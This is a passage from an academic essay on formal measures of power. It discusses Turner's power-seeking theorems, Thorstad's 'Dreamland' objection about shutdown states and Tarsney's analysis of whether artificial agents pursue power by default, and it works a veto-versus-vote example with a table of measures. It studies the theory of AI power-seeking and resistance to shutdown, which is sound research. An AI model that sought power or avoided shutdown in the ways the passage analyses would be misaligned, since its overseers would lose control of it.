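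Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we describe the world. In Turner and colleagues' model, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so it offers almost no options. Suppose we replace it with "Dreamland", a large set of states that the agent can move among freely but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same reasoning suggests that most agents would go there. If they would, we have an easy way to retire dangerous agents. If they wouldn't, because the states in Dreamland are all much alike, then counting states was a poor guide to their behaviour in the original model too.

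Turner had extended the theorems in his thesis to a wide range of decision procedures that people can redirect from one goal to another, and he thinks useful methods of training AI can often be redirected in this way. This helps answer the objection that the original theorems cover only perfect decision-makers, but it doesn't show which goals training will produce. Thorstad's own evidence on that question is limited. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. What a model writes in a conversation may differ from what an agent does when it can act.

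In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its goals. He assumes that the distribution of goals treats all outcomes alike, rules out no possible goal, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. Under these assumptions, the agent is more likely than not to choose a larger set of possibilities over a smaller set within it. But Tarsney proves that no ranking that compares every pair of situations can always match which one the agent is more likely to choose.

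We can adapt his proof to the four rooms. Suppose the porter offers B two schemes. With a veto, B rules out one room and the porter draws lots among the other three. With a vote, B names a room and gets it half the time, and otherwise the porter draws lots among the other three. The table compares the two schemes, with ζ = 2 and no discount for delay in the last two rows.

| | Veto | Vote |
|---|---|---|
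| Average value if B finds one room worth 0 and the rest worth 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Average value if B finds one room worth 1 and the rest worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| POWER, each room worth 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Channel-capacity empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Goal-attainment power, goals of being in each room | −1.17 bits | 0 bits |
| Goal-attainment power, with goals of avoiding each room added | 2.15 bits | 1.92 bits |

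None of these calculations favours any particular room, yet they rank the schemes differently. The veto is better if B is easy to please, because B mainly needs to avoid the one bad room, while the vote is better if B is hard to please and mainly needs to get the one good room. Neutrality between outcomes therefore isn't enough to determine which scheme gives B more power.

Tarsney thinks this matters less for agents that could gain almost total power. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can do everything that any other agent can, so the inclusion order puts it at the top. Most agents would find near-total power almost as attractive as total power, unless they could already expect to do well without it or seeking it had serious downsides.

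Even absolute power in this sense need not be power-over. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. By his definition, each friend has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's power.

### Would several measures be better than one?

Some of the remaining disagreement is about facts, such as whether U.S. Steel's reputation kept Gary's council quiet, or which goals AI systems acquire in training. Researchers could learn more about both questions, but the evidence may be hard to get, and a better definition of power wouldn't replace it.

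Many other disagreements arise because people want to measure power for different purposes. An engineer deciding which passwords to give an AI system needs to know the worst it could do with them. Someone designing a menu for the same system needs to know how often users will pick the wrong command. A worst-case measure suits the engineer and goal-attainment power suits the designer, so they don't need to agree on one measure. Morriss and Haugaard are most convincing about cases like these.

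But some disagreements are about values. Carter, Kramer and Pettit could agree on every fact about A's unused keys and still disagree about whether B is free. Gallie's idea fits this dispute better than it fits power in general, because all three regard freedom as an achievement worth having.

Reporting several measures helps when people have different purposes. If we report both B's POWER given A's actual behaviour and B's guaranteed value, Carter and Kramer can use the first, Pettit can use the second, and the gap between the two values shows how much B depends on A's goodwill. If the same situation scores highest on every measure, we may not need to choose between the measures.

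But even if the measures disagree, an AI system that can offer B either the veto or the vote, but not both, has to pick one. Its designers can't combine the rows of that table without deciding how much weight to give each row.

Agreement between measures can also be misleading. As we saw, option count, channel-capacity empowerment and POWER all fail to detect A persuading B to want only Room 1. Adding another measure that fails in the same way would make us more confident that B had lost nothing, without giving us any new reason to think so.
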